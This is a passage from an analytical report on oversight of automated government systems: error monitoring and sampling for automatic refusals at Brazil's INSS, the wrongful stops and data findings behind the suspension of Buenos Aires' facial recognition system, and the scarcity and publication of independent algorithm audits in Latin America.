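INSS's ordinance on automation provides a form that any staff member can use to report that the system has not followed the rules. CGU read the 348 reports that staff sent between January and October 2022. Some described serious faults, such as the software asking claimants for documents they had already sent and calculating a qualifying period in a way that breached a court order.

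One employee followed up on these reports, with no set method or schedule. INSS logged them in a spreadsheet, but CGU could not tell from it whether anyone had fixed the problems. INSS also had a live dashboard showing which scenarios were most common and how many ended in a refusal. Managers could have seen the surge in maternity refusals there, but only one employee looked at it regularly.

Even with more staff to read them, the reports would have covered very few of the errors. CGU counted 869,558 automatic refusals for 2022, and TCU later found an error rate of about 11% for early 2024. If the same rate applied in 2022, roughly 95,000 refusals that year were wrong. The 348 reports would have covered less than 1% of these, even if each concerned a different refusal.

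INSS can also reopen a finished claim when its checks reveal an inconsistency or a fault in the connection between two systems. The ordinance lists four faults that automatically reopen a claim. In one, Workflow, the tool that matches claims to scenarios, closes a claim without sending the benefit system all the data it needs. In another, the taxpayer number on the benefit differs from the claimant's.

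All four are faults in how systems exchange or process data. If a mother misreads a question and answers "no", and every system passes that answer on correctly, nothing triggers a reopening. The internal auditors considered this gap one of the causes of INSS's weak monitoring.

CGU showed that INSS could have caught some other errors by comparing its decisions with existing government databases. For the five benefits it examined, CGU found 1,115 grants to people who, according to other records, had died before the benefit began. Software made 144 of these grants, 118 of them after the death had been recorded. CGU also found 233 automatic grants that appeared to duplicate another benefit of the same kind with the same filing date.

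Such comparisons are inexpensive and can cover every decision. They work best for detecting payments that should not have been made, because a death or a second pension leaves a record. They can also detect some wrongful refusals, such as when the employment register shows that a mother had stopped working. But comparing databases cannot detect that a farm worker was refused because she left ten years off a form if those years were never registered anywhere.

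### The pilot that re-examined automatic decisions

On 27 March 2025, INSS created a pilot programme to check automatic decisions. Officials would follow a manual to re-examine grants and refusals and record whether the software had applied the rules correctly. The pilot covered retirement and survivors' pensions, maternity pay, and the assistance benefits for disabled and elderly people.

This was the right kind of instrument, and it would have been most useful for the assistance benefits, which neither TCU's error rates nor the internal audit covered.

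The pilot was to last 90 days, with one possible 90-day extension. Counting from the date of the ordinance, it should have ended by late September 2025 even with the extension. The internal auditors were still examining the system in October and had seen no results from the pilot when they finished their tests. INSS does not appear to have published any since.

For any results to be useful, the reviewers would have to check whether each claimant was entitled to the benefit. If they counted as errors only the cases where the software had departed from its scenario, even the maternity rule would pass.

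### INSS already samples its officials' work

INSS has measured the quality of its officials' decisions for years. Under Supertec, supervisors review a random sample of finished claims, and INSS calculates the share that needed no correction to the procedure or the outcome. INSS reports that this share had hardly changed all year and was 83.8% in December 2025, against a target of 90.8%.

The figure is imperfect because supervisors miss many errors, but managers could use it to see that quality was below target and where it was worst. The southern region's figure fell from 83.4% in March to 77.0% in December. INSS responded by holding technical meetings in every region.

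INSS had no equivalent check for decisions made by software. It told CGU in 2023 that checking automatic decisions would require extending Supertec to include samples of them. Managers added that the review form needed updating because INSS had designed it for decisions made by people. In March 2026, INSS told Agência Pública that it monitored the quality of its analyses, citing Supertec's 2025 figure of 84%. INSS's own evaluation describes Supertec as monitoring analyses by staff, so that figure is not evidence that automatic decisions were sound.

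### The same findings in 2020, 2023 and 2026

CGU first audited INSS's automation in 2020 and made six recommendations. The table shows four of the problems CGU found in 2020 and their status in its second audit in 2023 and in the internal audit of January 2026.

| Problem | 2020 | 2023 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for automation | Not formally assigned at working level | Assigned in INSS's rules | Not among the findings |
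| Indicators | No adequate indicators or targets | One of five planned indicators working | One indicator, the share decided automatically |
| Record of the decision | Too little documentation of automatic grants | Partly fixed, with reasons in all 65 refusals sampled | Required extracts complete in 20 of 261 refusals |
| Gaps in contribution records | Claimants needed more chance to deal with them | Automatic grants still left out missing periods | Grants still made before claimants could prove disputed periods |

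INSS clearly fixed the first problem. It also made progress on the third, but the last two figures in that row are not directly comparable. CGU checked whether the file explained the refusal, while the internal auditors looked for all the system extracts that INSS's rules require, and their sample included benefits that CGU had not covered.

The lack of indicators lasted longest, although INSS had a plan to fix it. By mid-2022 it had designed four more indicators, including the share of automatic decisions later reopened and an index of how many complied with the rules. They were first due in December 2022, then in January 2023. INSS told CGU that technical and conceptual difficulties had delayed the calculations. Three years later, the internal auditors found only the original measure in use.

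INSS did not dispute these findings in 2023 or in 2026. In the later audit, INSS's auditors recommended better indicators and a way to find out from claimants whether they understood the forms. None of the replies quoted in the audit specifically addresses either recommendation, and the auditors took the lack of objections as acceptance. The 180-day deadline runs from the date the auditors entered the recommendations in a tracking system, so if they did that in January, the deadline passed in July.

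The auditors suggested tracking decisions by benefit and outcome, repeat claims by the same person, and the share of decisions that INSS later reverses. These figures would have exposed the Zika refusals quickly. But they wouldn't show how many decisions were wrong, because INSS reverses a decision only after someone questions it.

INSS dropped its 55% target for the share of automatic decisions from its 2026 action plan, approved on 4 March (INSS, 2026). The plan keeps the objective of expanding automation but lists only one project under it, INSS Empresa. It also lowers the target for Supertec's compliance rate to 87.02%. Without the 55% target, INSS has one less reason to automate decisions just to reach a number, but the plan includes no measure of whether automatic decisions are correct.

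It is less clear whether INSS has given up the goal itself. In June 2026, TCU found that INSS was making no significant progress towards 50% automatic grants, according to a summary by Grupo JML. But the target in the 2025 plan was 55% of all decisions, including refusals. TCU may have been using an older goal, or the summary may have confused grants with decisions. TCU also found too little evidence to show that INSS's move to newer computer systems, completed in 2026, had improved performance, and recommended that INSS and Dataprev find out whether it had.

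### What a direct measure would cost

INSS could estimate its error rate by drawing automatic refusals at random and having officials decide each one afresh. The number of cases it needs is

n = z² × p × (1 − p) / e²

where p is the expected error rate, e is the acceptable margin of error and z depends on the level of confidence. For 95% confidence z is 1.96, because about 95% of random samples give an estimate within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate, and equals the square root of p(1 − p)/n. Setting 1.96 standard errors equal to e and solving for n gives the formula.

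TCU's estimate of 10.94%, which Anota Manaus also reported, is a reasonable value for p. A margin of one percentage point then requires a sample of 3.8416 × 0.1094 × 0.8906 / 0.0001, or about 3,700 cases. A margin of two points requires about 940, because doubling the margin divides the sample size by four.

INSS would not know the error rate in advance, so the table shows how the sample changes with it.

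| Expected error rate | Cases for ±1 point | Cases for ±2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,825 | 457 |
| 10.94% | 3,743 | 936 |
| 20% | 6,147 | 1,537 |
| 50% (the largest sample needed) | 9,604 | 2,401 |

The total number of refusals hardly affects the sample size needed. Adjusting for the 280,231 automatic refusals in the first half of 2025 reduces the sample only from 3,743 to 3,694, and a system that refused ten times as many people would need a sample of almost the same size.

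At 30 minutes a case, 3,743 reviews would take about 1,870 hours, or six months' work for two full-time officials. That may be optimistic, because at the pace Supertec's supervisors kept in 2021 and early 2022, the whole team would need eight months, or two months for the smaller sample. But 3,743 reviews would have been enough, and that is about an eighth of the nearly 30,000 that INSS cited in its reply to TCU.

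The choice of margin depends on how many people a percentage point represents. According to O Popular's *Fila do INSS cai para 1,55 milhão em julho* (2026), INSS refused an average of 668,600 claims a month between January and May 2026, counting refusals by both officials and software. One percentage point of those refusals is about 6,700 claims a month. Refusals were 66.5% higher than in 2021, but grants had grown slightly faster, so these totals don't suggest that INSS was clearing its queue by refusing a larger share of claims, though they can't show whether it was refusing the right people.

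Besides producing a percentage, a sample would show reviewers which grounds for refusal recur. If INSS had sampled 3,743 of its automatic refusals in 2022, about 220 would have been maternity claims refused because the woman answered that she had not left work. Even the smaller sample would have included about 56. Officials had seldom refused claims on this ground, so a reviewer who kept seeing it would have had good reason to call some of the women.

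Rare types of refusal need separate attention because a sample of 3,743 refusals from the first half of 2025 would have contained only about seven Zika refusals, too few to estimate an error rate. INSS could review all 541 Zika refusals, or sample more heavily from benefits with few refusals and weight the results when calculating the overall rate. Estimating the error rate for each of the six benefits to within two percentage points would take about 5,600 cases in total if the rates were all near 11%. INSS would also need a separate sample of grants to find people who were receiving less than they were owed.

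The margin of error reflects only chance in which cases were sampled. If reviewers missed half of the wrong refusals, a true rate of 10.94% would appear as about 5.5%, however many cases they read. If a second official independently decided a few hundred of the same cases, INSS could see how often reviewers disagree and would have a basis for correcting the estimate.

### Why more reports would not give an error rate

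INSS could instead try to collect more feedback forms, or count appeals, which it receives in far greater numbers. But the number of reports depends on both how many decisions are wrong and how likely someone is to notice and report each one. INSS doesn't know that likelihood, so it can't work out how many decisions are wrong. If reports doubled after a training course on the form, INSS couldn't tell whether the software was making twice as many mistakes or staff were just reporting more of them.

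Receiving more reports, such as appeals, doesn't make them representative of all decisions. In a random sample, INSS sets the chance that each decision is chosen, so a claimant who doesn't understand her letter is as likely to be included as one with a lawyer. Among appeals, the claimant with a lawyer is much more likely to be counted, whether INSS receives 500 appeals or 50,000.

The form also becomes less informative as automation grows. Staff can report only the errors they see, and when software handles a claim from filing to refusal, officials may never open it. Reports could therefore fall as INSS automated more decisions, even if the software's error rate stayed the same or rose.

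Forms and appeals are still worth reading because they can reveal faults too rare for a sample to catch. A member of staff reported the breach of the court order. A random sample of a few thousand might have contained no such case, or one that a reviewer took for an isolated mistake.

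## Oversight bodies required by law: facial recognition in Buenos Aires

An agency that monitors itself as poorly as INSS did may still have to answer to outsiders with legal powers. In Buenos Aires, the law gave two bodies that role for the SRFP, the city's facial recognition system for finding fugitives. A commission of city legislators was supposed to monitor how the city used it, and the security ministry had to report every year to the commission and the city's Ombudsman. The law also restricted searches to a national list of wanted people. But the legislature didn't form the commission, and the ministry didn't send the reports. Only a lawsuit revealed whom the system had been searching for.

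### From a camera to a police stop

The ministry switched on the SRFP in April 2019. Judge Elena Liberatori's September 2022 ruling, *O.D.I.A. y otros contra GCBA* (Juzgado de 1ra Instancia en lo Contencioso Administrativo y Tributario Nº 4, 2022), describes how the system worked, based partly on another judge's visit to the police monitoring centre.

The city had about 9,500 cameras and licences to run the software on 300 of them at a time, which staff could move between cameras, for example to cover a large event. The software compared each passing face with stored photographs of wanted people. When it found a match, an operator at the centre radioed an officer in the street, who stopped the person and checked their identity. The officer then contacted the court that wanted the person, and the court decided whether the police should hold them.

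The names came from CONARC, a national database of records submitted by courts across Argentina. It held about 35,000 records when the SRFP started and about 40,000 by the time of the court case. It covers fugitives and people whom a court has summoned or is trying to locate, although it is often called a list of fugitives. CELS, a human rights organisation that joined the lawsuit, objected that the database included minors and people wanted for minor offences.

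CONARC has no photographs, so every morning the city's software collected the new entries, sent each person's identity number to RENAPER, the national registry of persons, and received the photograph on file. If a court clerk had typed the wrong number, the system would load another person's photograph and search for that person instead.

### A correct match to the wrong man

In 2019, police arrested Guillermo Ibarrola at Retiro station for an armed robbery in Bahía Blanca, a city 600 kilometres away where he had never been. According to Pulitzer Center's *The Twisted Eye in the Sky Over Buenos Aires* (2023), an investigation for the magazine WIRED, they kept him in a small cell at the station for six days and told him he could face 15 years in prison. They had already taken him to Bahía Blanca when a prosecutor noticed that the suspect was a slightly older man with the same name. Police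 had arrested the wrong man because someone had entered his identity number instead of the suspect's.

The software correctly matched the man at the station to the photograph. The officer's check couldn't reveal the error because Ibarrola's name and number were both the same as those on the list.

An identity check catches face-matching errors much better than it catches errors in the list. If the software confuses two people who look alike, the person's document will show a different name and number, and the officer can let them go. To catch an error in the list, someone has to compare it with the court's own file.

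The Ombudsman's office collected other cases. In May 2019 police stopped a man at a metro station over a warrant for someone with a different surname. Officials wrote to two police forces and the national registry asking them to correct the entry, but six months later his number was still on the list. Another man spent more than three hours in custody that June over a robbery case from 2002. His entry was still there in September, and in July 2022 forensic examiners found that the SRFP still held the face of a man with the same initials, apparently him, who was not wanted by police. In July 2019, eight officers ran after a woman over a warrant that a court had apparently withdrawn.

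The director of the registry that runs CONARC told the court that such errors could continue despite regular checks. Suspects give false details, court staff make mistakes, and courts can be slow to report that a person is no longer wanted. Neither the city's ministry nor its legislature had made a formal agreement with the registry or consulted it about the law on the SRFP.

The city argued that it was not responsible for errors in a national database. Liberatori rejected this because the law tied the SRFP to that database and the system had to be judged as a whole. She was right, because a wrong number does limited harm in a database that police consult after they have stopped someone for another reason, but once the city connects the database to cameras, the police may stop the same innocent person every time he takes the train.

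### How often the system was wrong

The appeal judgment in *O.D.I.A. y otros contra GCBA* (Cámara de Apelaciones en lo CATyRC, Sala I, 2023) cites a 2019 city document that recorded 1,648 people handed over to the courts and 141 "false positives". On those figures, the system was right 92% of the time. ODIA, the digital rights organisation that brought the lawsuit, put the system's effectiveness at 54% by dividing the same 1,648 people by 3,059 alerts.

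The two rates differ because many alerts ended in neither outcome. An officer may have arrived too late, or the court may have said it no longer wanted the person. ODIA also compared alerts up to mid-August with people handed over by the end of October, so the share would have been even lower if it had counted alerts up to October.

Neither rate measures how often the software confused two faces. CELS described the 141 people as victims of an error by the technology, while Pulitzer Center, citing city officials, attributes at least 140 cases besides Ibarrola's to errors in the database. The city told the court that it had recorded no false positives since adjusting the system in September 2019, and that any wrongful arrests came from CONARC. The city gave no breakdown that would let anyone check this. The 1,648 may also include people like Ibarrola, whom the police handed over to a court.

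The ministry said it had run tests before the launch to reduce errors. Liberatori found that the ministry never specified the tests or proved that it had run them.

### The safeguards and when they arrived

When the SRFP started, its main safeguards came from Resolution 398, the ministerial order that created it. The resolution limited the system to people on CONARC and invited the Ombudsman to audit it. The ministry was supposed to arrange an audit agreement within 30 days, but the two sides did not sign one until 17 March 2020, almost eleven months after the resolution. Regular use of the system ended five days later, as the pandemic began.

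The Ombudsman's office had been documenting wrongful stops since May 2019, without waiting for the agreement. Its staff visited the monitoring centre, requested documents and went to court over some of the errors. In August 2020 the office warned the legislature that it could not yet guarantee that the error rate was no longer high, and recommended a study of the system's effects on personal data. But the office had no authority to switch the system off. The ministry had not registered the SRFP's database with the office, as the city's data protection law required.

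In late 2020 the legislature wrote the SRFP into the city's security law. The amendment prohibited adding anyone not on CONARC to the system without a court order. It also provided for the oversight commission, made up of the chairs of the justice and security committees and three other legislators, who could call in experts and civil society organisations. A year later the legislature confirmed to the court that it had not formed the commission. CELS asked it to do so in April 2022 (CELS, 2022).

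Liberatori counted the missing commission among the causes of the violations. Its absence can't have caused the wrongful arrests of 2019, because the law that created the commission came after regular use of the system had ended. A working commission could still have investigated what the system had done and helped decide whether the city should restart it.

The ministry's internal auditor had also taken no part in the project. The city pointed to an audit by the University of La Plata, but had signed the agreement for it two years after the launch, when the system was already off. The city gave the court no final report from that audit.

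### What the examiners found

The first judge in the case, Andrés Gallardo, compelled the national justice ministry to hand over the CONARC list and RENAPER to hand over a record of the city's requests for personal data. The city had made millions of requests for a system that should have needed photographs of about 40,000 people. In April 2022 he suspended the SRFP and ordered the federal Airport Security Police to seize and examine its data.

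Two officers from the city's own police observed the examination and endorsed its conclusions. Their endorsement makes the findings more credible, because the two forces answered to rival governments.

The most widely reported numbers measure different things.

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 9.9 million | The ministry's requests to RENAPER, April 2019 to March 2022 |
| 7.09 million | Different people in the first 9.4 million of those requests |
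| 40,689 | Records of people in the SRFP's own database |
| 8,045 | Identity numbers in that database but not in the CONARC lists |
| 7,414 | Identity numbers in the file that updated the database but not in the CONARC lists |
| 15,459 | The sum of 8,045 and 7,414 |

RENAPER told the court that the ministry had a single connection for all its queries and that its records did not show the purpose of each one, so a request to RENAPER was not necessarily a facial recognition search. Liberatori nevertheless concluded that the ministry had obtained the data to feed the SRFP.

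The examiners' figures count against that conclusion. They found 7,049,057 identity numbers that appeared in only one of the two sources they compared, RENAPER's record of requests and the SRFP's database. (The ruling places these numbers in the SRFP, which is impossible because its database held only 40,689 records.) Subtracting them from the 7,087,359 people in the requests leaves about 38,300 who were in both. So more than 99% of the people whose data the ministry had requested were not in the SRFP when the examiners looked. The ministry could have loaded their data and later deleted it, but the examiners found signs of only a few hundred deletions.

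CELS gives a higher figure, 7.5 million people, in its account of the case, *The Court of Appeals of the City of Buenos Aires confirmed the unconstitutionality...* That figure may include the roughly 508,000 requests made after December 2021, which the 7.09 million total excludes.

Liberatori wrote that the ministry had loaded the 15,459 people into the system without a legal basis. This is a more serious problem for the city, though the number is uncertain. She added together two files, one of which supplied the other, and based on the ruling, the same people may appear in both. If everyone in the smaller file is also in the larger one, the total is 8,045.

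Some of those 8,045 may once have been on the list. According to the ruling, the justice ministry supplied two CONARC lists, one from the day the SRFP started and one from later. If the examiners had only those two, anyone a court added after the first list and removed before the second would seem never to have been wanted. There could be many such people, because the registry cut CONARC from 46,000 records to 33,000 in a clean-up that began in October 2020.

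The examiners also found 84 people entered under the name "INTERPOL". None of them were on CONARC, and some of the photographs carried the watermark of Peru's identity registry. These records show that people could be added outside the automatic process, although city officials had told Gallardo that the process was fully automatic. The security minister, Marcelo D'Alessandro, had said that his staff were unable to load a missing child when a juvenile judge became involved. The police may have had good reasons to look for people wanted by Interpol, but the rules required a court order.

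The examiners also concluded from gaps in the database's automatic numbering that someone had manually deleted 356 records of people. Databases can skip a number when an attempt to add a record fails, so gaps alone do not prove that anyone deleted records. If the records did exist, nobody can now check whether a court had asked for searches for those people.

The examiners could not link user accounts with names such as "Admin", "Testing" and "temporal" to a person. Liberatori treated all 17 accounts with administrator rights as anonymous, while the Pulitzer Center reports at least six accounts without a real identity. Even one anonymous administrator would make it hard to establish who had added or deleted a record.

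The logs recorded occasional use of the system until 12 December 2020, although officials said they had turned it off that April. The city lifted the formal suspension of the contract sometime in 2020, so some of this use may have been authorised, but its purpose is unknown.

Gallardo never learned which company had supplied the face-matching algorithm. The city would not tell him, and an employee of Danaide, the local firm that held the contract, refused to answer even under oath. The city told the court that it had bought licences for a service, did not own the source code and could not make the developer reveal it. The supplier may have been NtechLab, a Russian-founded company that Biometric Update had named as the supplier in 2020, according to the outlet's article *Problems in Argentina's justice system exacerbated by public facial recognition*.

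In the legal article *Sistema de Reconocimiento Facial de Prófugos*, Costa identifies the purchase of the software and the secrecy around it as two "blind spots" in the appeal ruling. A contract requiring the supplier to identify itself and cooperate with the courts would have spared Gallardo this part of his inquiry.

### The city's explanation and the judge's removal

D'Alessandro said the millions of requests came from ordinary identity checks, including a programme to keep offenders out of football stadiums. The ministry had requested data on Vice President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner 226 times and on President Alberto Fernández 76 times. D'Alessandro attributed the vice president's total to the many criminal cases against her, in which courts asked the police to confirm her identity. He insisted that nobody used facial recognition to look for anyone without a court order.

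Identity checks could explain why so few of these people were in the SRFP. The agreement with RENAPER was also broader than Liberatori suggested, since it covered crime prevention and investigation as well as court-ordered tasks. But the ministry has not published a breakdown of why it needed data on 7 million people, about one in six Argentines. D'Alessandro said that staff could trace every query to a user, which is hard to reconcile with the anonymous accounts, at least for the SRFP.

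According to a resolution by federal prosecutors (Ministerio Público Fiscal, 2023), the agreement also required the ministry to destroy the data once it no longer needed them and to sign a record of the destruction in front of a RENAPER representative. Sergio Rodríguez, the prosecutor who investigated the requests, said he had found no such record.

The city told the first-instance court in 2021 that the SRFP had identified 2,048 people wanted by the courts since April 2019. Deputy mayor Emmanuel Ferrario said that facial recognition had led to the arrest of more than 2,000 "murderers and rapists", as reported in El Cronista's *El vicejefe de Gobierno porteño cruzó a Milei*. But by the city's own account, removing minor offences had cut the list from 46,000 records to 19,000, so most of the entries had not concerned serious crimes. Finding 2,048 wanted people is a real benefit, and a fair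 assessment of the system would have to weigh it against the wrongful stops.

The city also challenged Gallardo, accusing him of bias and of exceeding his powers. D'Alessandro objected that Gallardo had staged a "media show" by publishing the names of public figures whose data the ministry had requested. In July 2022 the city's highest court removed Gallardo from the case and upheld the city's appeal against his suspension order, according to La Nación's *Reconocimiento facial* (2022). More than a dozen judges had supported him in a letter.

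The challenge removed Gallardo from the case, but Liberatori, who took over, still ruled against the system. The police examiners had finished their report before Gallardo left, and she relied on it.

### Conditions for a restart

On 7 September 2022 Liberatori ruled that the article of Resolution 398 that launched the SRFP was unconstitutional, because the city had started the system without the safeguards the law required. She also annulled everything the ministry had done with the system without a verifiable court order. She left in place the law that permits the SRFP, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Judge declares Buenos Aires' Fugitive Facial Recognition System Unconstitutional* points out, so the city could use the system again if it met her conditions.

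Those conditions were not entirely clear. In her reasoning, Liberatori said a restart needed working oversight bodies, a register of the surveillance systems, a study of the impact on personal data and a public debate. But in her formal orders, she made the restart depend only on the commission and the Ombudsman.

The appeal court upheld her decision on 28 April 2023 and set its own conditions. According to CELS, the oversight bodies had to be established and working, and the city had to investigate whether the system affected people differently depending on their personal characteristics and tell the public how the system operated. The investigation was an important addition because the police examiners had studied the SRFP's records, not how accurately it recognised different groups.

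### Who would audit the system

The parties then disagreed about how to conduct that investigation. In February 2024 a court kept the system switched off and told the city, ODIA, CELS and Fundación Vía Libre, another digital rights group, to agree on an institutional framework, a budget and a method for an audit. Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires' controversial facial recognition network remains in limbo* describes the dispute that followed.

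One proposal was a "black box" audit, in which testers without access to the code run the software on faces whose correct matches they know and count its errors. ODIA's president, Tomás Pomar, accepted that this is standard in the market but thought it insufficient for such a critical state system. The ministry also offered to switch on the SRFP and audit it while it ran. Vía Libre's president, Beatriz Busaniche, replied that the rulings prohibited any use until the legal controls were in place.

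A black box test is well suited to the appeal court's question about unequal effects. With enough photographs of women, men and people with different skin tones, testers could measure whether the software misidentified people in some groups more often than in others. Access to the code would add little to that measurement.

However, no test of the matching software would have found the wrong identity number that led to Ibarrola's detention, or the records loaded for people who were not in CONARC. The police examiners found those records and the anonymous accounts on the ministry's servers, without the supplier's code. The parties could therefore have combined a black box test with full access to the ministry's databases and logs, which would have covered most of the known failures even without the supplier's cooperation.

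The offer to audit the system in operation had some merit, because crowds and poor light can make software perform worse in a station than in a laboratory. But the police would have been stopping people based on untested alerts. A closed trial with volunteers walking past the cameras would have provided the same information more safely, if the court had allowed it.

### The position in late 2026

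The SRFP was still suspended when Amnesty International published *Sensing the Surveillance State* in August 2026. JURIST's article on the report, *Amnesty International decries Argentina's expanding AI surveillance as tool of social control*, adds that the legislature had still not set up the commission and that the Ombudsman had never filed the required reports.

JURIST, a legal news service, wrongly dates the lawsuit to 2024, so its account needs some caution. Victoria Montenegro, an opposition legislator, told WIRED in 2023 that she was a member of the commission, which had been set up after the scandal but had never met. The legislature may have named members without the commission ever starting work, or the commission may have lapsed later. The missing reports may not be the Ombudsman's fault, because the law requires the ministry to send the information each year. In early 2022 the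 Ombudsman's office said it had asked for this information and not received it.

Brodersen (2025) reports in *Reconocimiento facial* that several provinces were adopting facial recognition systems like the one the courts had stopped in the capital. Any that rely on CONARC will reproduce its errors.

President Javier Milei's government has also expanded surveillance nationally. As a deputy in 2022, Milei shared Gallardo's decision against the SRFP on social media. In July 2024 the national security ministry created an AI unit whose functions include real-time facial recognition. Amnesty International found that the resolution creating the unit did not mention external oversight. The ministry told Amnesty that the federal police use facial recognition only on evidence from existing court investigations, not live in the street. A protocol from November 2024 governs that use.

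In October 2025 the ministry bought a licence for Clearview AI, which searches a database of more than 70 billion images collected from the internet. The city government bought the same service a month later. The rulings set conditions only for restarting the SRFP, so they don't appear to prevent the city from using a different tool to identify someone in a photograph.

### Why the court could not make oversight happen

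A court can enforce a suspension fairly easily, because the ministry only has to leave the system off and the claimants can go back to the judge if it doesn't. Oversight, by contrast, requires legislators to hold meetings, ask questions and follow up on the answers for as long as the system runs.

Liberatori made the commission a condition for restarting the SRFP but did not order the legislature to form it. This put pressure on the ministry, but the legislature fills the seats, and legislators faced no penalty for doing nothing. Some of the activists wanted a total ban, so they also had little reason to hurry. The deadlock has prevented further wrongful stops by the SRFP, but it has also left nobody with a duty to find out why the ministry requested data on 7 million people.

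The commission would not have been useful even if a judge had gone further and ordered the legislature to appoint members. Montenegro said the government gave her no information, and asked how she was supposed to monitor the system without it.

The law itself requires too little. The ministry's yearly report has to cover the software's technical specifications, any changes to the devices and the criteria for placing cameras. It doesn't have to state how many people the police stopped by mistake, how many records came from outside CONARC or who deleted any. A commission that met every month and received every report on time could still have missed all of this. Gallardo found the first signs by obtaining two lists from national agencies and comparing them. The law could have required the commission to do the same every year.

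## Independent audits: access, publication and follow-up

The examiners in Buenos Aires could open the security ministry's servers because a judge had ordered it. Few outside auditors have that power, and they need more than access. An audit also requires funding, a mandate from either the agency or a court, and records of what the system decided and what happened to people afterwards. People outside the agency must be able to read the findings, and somebody must have a duty to act on them. Most of the known audits in Latin America lacked at least one of these conditions.

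### What the count includes

In their July 2026 paper, Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted fewer than twenty audits and assessments, mostly from a few Latin American countries and India. They found no fully published audit of a deployed AI system in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. The three academic audits they found in India tested commercial face and speech recognition services, not government systems.

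They list five audits in the strict sense for Latin America, covering a hospital alert system called Robot Laura, the child-welfare model, a job-matching algorithm, the Salta pregnancy model and the SRFP. The clients never released the reports on the child-welfare model and the job-matching algorithm, so only three of the five have been published.

The total depends on how assessments are counted. GobLab, a lab at Chile's Adolfo Ibáñez University, has assessed more than a dozen public-sector models since 2021 and published summaries. Eticas made thirteen lighter assessments in Africa and Asia Pacific for a German development programme. Counted individually, these would already exceed twenty-five, so each group must have been counted as a single case or left out.

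They also omit the Brazilian state audits of INSS, perhaps because INSS's software applies fixed rules. Still, audits should produce findings like TCU's error rate for automatic refusals. But even if the count were two or three times as high, it would be very small compared with the more than 1,000 systems that researchers in Bogotá have documented.

### Robot Laura

Robot Laura warns hospital staff when a patient may be deteriorating. By 2021 it had processed 8.6 million visits at 40 Brazilian hospitals and clinics. The model estimates a patient's chance of dying in hospital from their age, sex, location in the hospital, length of stay and five sets of vital signs taken over 24 hours. If the estimate passes a threshold chosen with the local medical team, an alert appears on a screen in the ward.

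The Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) commissioned Eticas to audit the system and published the full report, *Robô Laura* (2021). The developer supplied 2,874 patient records from 2020, all from one unnamed hospital in southern Brazil. The auditors excluded seven minors and compared the system's alerts with patient deaths. The table gives their counts for the youngest adults, with the last two rows calculated from those counts.

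| Patients aged 18–39 | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 143 | 217 |
| Died | 20 (14.0%) | 12 (5.5%) |
| Flagged as high risk | 28 | 28 |
| Flagged and died | 19 | 11 |
| Precision | 67.9% | 39.3% |
| Detection rate | 95.0% | 91.7% |
| Share of survivors flagged | 7.3% | 8.3% |

Laura's precision is lower for young women than for men mostly because fewer of the women died, so the gap overstates how much worse Laura works for them. Even if Laura had detected deaths and raised false alarms at the same rates for women as it did for men, its precision for women would have been only 43%. Each precision figure is also based on only 28 patients, so a rough 95% range for the true gap is 4 to 54 percentage points.

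The auditors concluded that Laura underestimates the risk to women aged 18 to 39, and recommended telling hospital staff about this. Their direct evidence was one missed death among 12 women, compared with one among 20 men. The gap was wider at ages 40 to 59, with four missed deaths of 52 among women and two of 60 among men, but those numbers are also small.

The other results for the youngest women suggest the opposite. Laura flagged 28 of them, more than twice the number who died (12). The audit's calibration analysis, which compares scores with actual death rates, also found that the scores generally overstated risk for both sexes. The recommended warning could therefore easily lead a nurse to misinterpret an alert.

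Flagging more patients than die isn't necessarily a fault, because a hospital may reasonably accept many false alarms to avoid missing a death. The alert threshold at this hospital was a score of 0.069, which the auditors called arbitrary and attributed mainly to how many alerts staff could handle. An alert therefore means that someone should check the patient.

The audit also could not establish whether Laura helps patients. If a doctor responds to an alert and saves someone, the comparison with deaths counts that alert as false. The records did not include treatment, so the auditors could not separate patients whom staff had rescued from those who had never been in danger. They cite Kalil and colleagues' 2018 study of 60 patients at one hospital, where the average time to attend to a patient fell from 305 to 280 minutes after the hospital introduced Laura. The time to prescribe antibiotics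 did not change significantly.

The bank, as the audit's client, had an interest in the outcome. In July 2020 it had approved a US$160,000 project for another Laura product, according to the IDB project page *Laura Digital Emergency Department (Laura Digital ED) with Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. In a blog post, the IDB describes the Laura team as allies of its AI ethics initiative who volunteered for the audit. The report criticises the system, and there is no sign that anyone softened it. But a developer that supplies the records may be able to pick a hospital where its product does well.

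Because the bank published the counts, anyone can recalculate the results and disagree with the auditors. It is less clear whether publication changed the system. Galdon Clavell and Magaard write that the audit informed the organisation running Laura, but do not say whether anyone recalibrated the model or warned staff.

### Two audits that the clients kept

Eticas delivered its audit of the child-welfare model in March 2020. The auditors had broad access to the data because the international institution that funded the model had requested the audit. The commissioning institutions never published the report. The auditors released a short summary six years later, but it lacks the kind of tables that let readers recheck the Laura results.

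In 2020 and 2021, Eticas audited a national algorithm that matched job seekers with vacancies, but the report is also unreleased. The auditors had the platform's full registration and matching records for 2018 to 2020, from a database of more than 25,000 job seekers, and examined bias, explainability and accountability. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe this work without naming the country or giving any results. The people who used the algorithm therefore have no way to find out whether it treated everyone fairly or, for example, steered women away from better jobs.

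A client can have good reasons to remove a page from an audit report or delay publication by a few months. The report may contain personal data, or describe a security weakness that the agency needs time to fix. These reasons hardly justify withholding the whole report for years.

The auditors bear some responsibility too, since they accepted confidentiality obligations that let the client decide whether to publish. They now recommend that funders require publication in the contract before the work begins, when nobody knows whether the findings will be embarrassing.

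*Applied and Filtered* (2026) reports on an audit at Barcelona's public employment agency, which cooperated throughout and allowed publication. An EU research programme supported the work, which may have made publication easier, because researchers generally expect to publish, whereas consultants deliver a report to a client.

### Sisbén IV without data or code

In 2020, Fundación Karisma, a Colombian digital rights organisation, published an analysis of Sisbén IV, a version of Colombia's household classification. Karisma had no access to the system's data or code, so Galdon Clavell and Magaard class the work as a documentary analysis rather than an audit.

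An analyst can learn from documents what information the state collects, what legal basis it claims and what officials say the score means. But to measure how many poor households score too high to qualify, the analyst would need the scores of a large sample of households and an independent measure of how they live.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard call the "black box" largely a myth, because auditors can learn most of what they need from a system's outcomes. Karisma could in principle have asked households for their survey answers and scores, then checked whether similar households got similar results. That would have been a useful test of consistency, but families who had just lost a benefit would probably have been keener to take part than others, so the sample would not have given a reliable error rate. That rate could be calculated from the records the agency holds.

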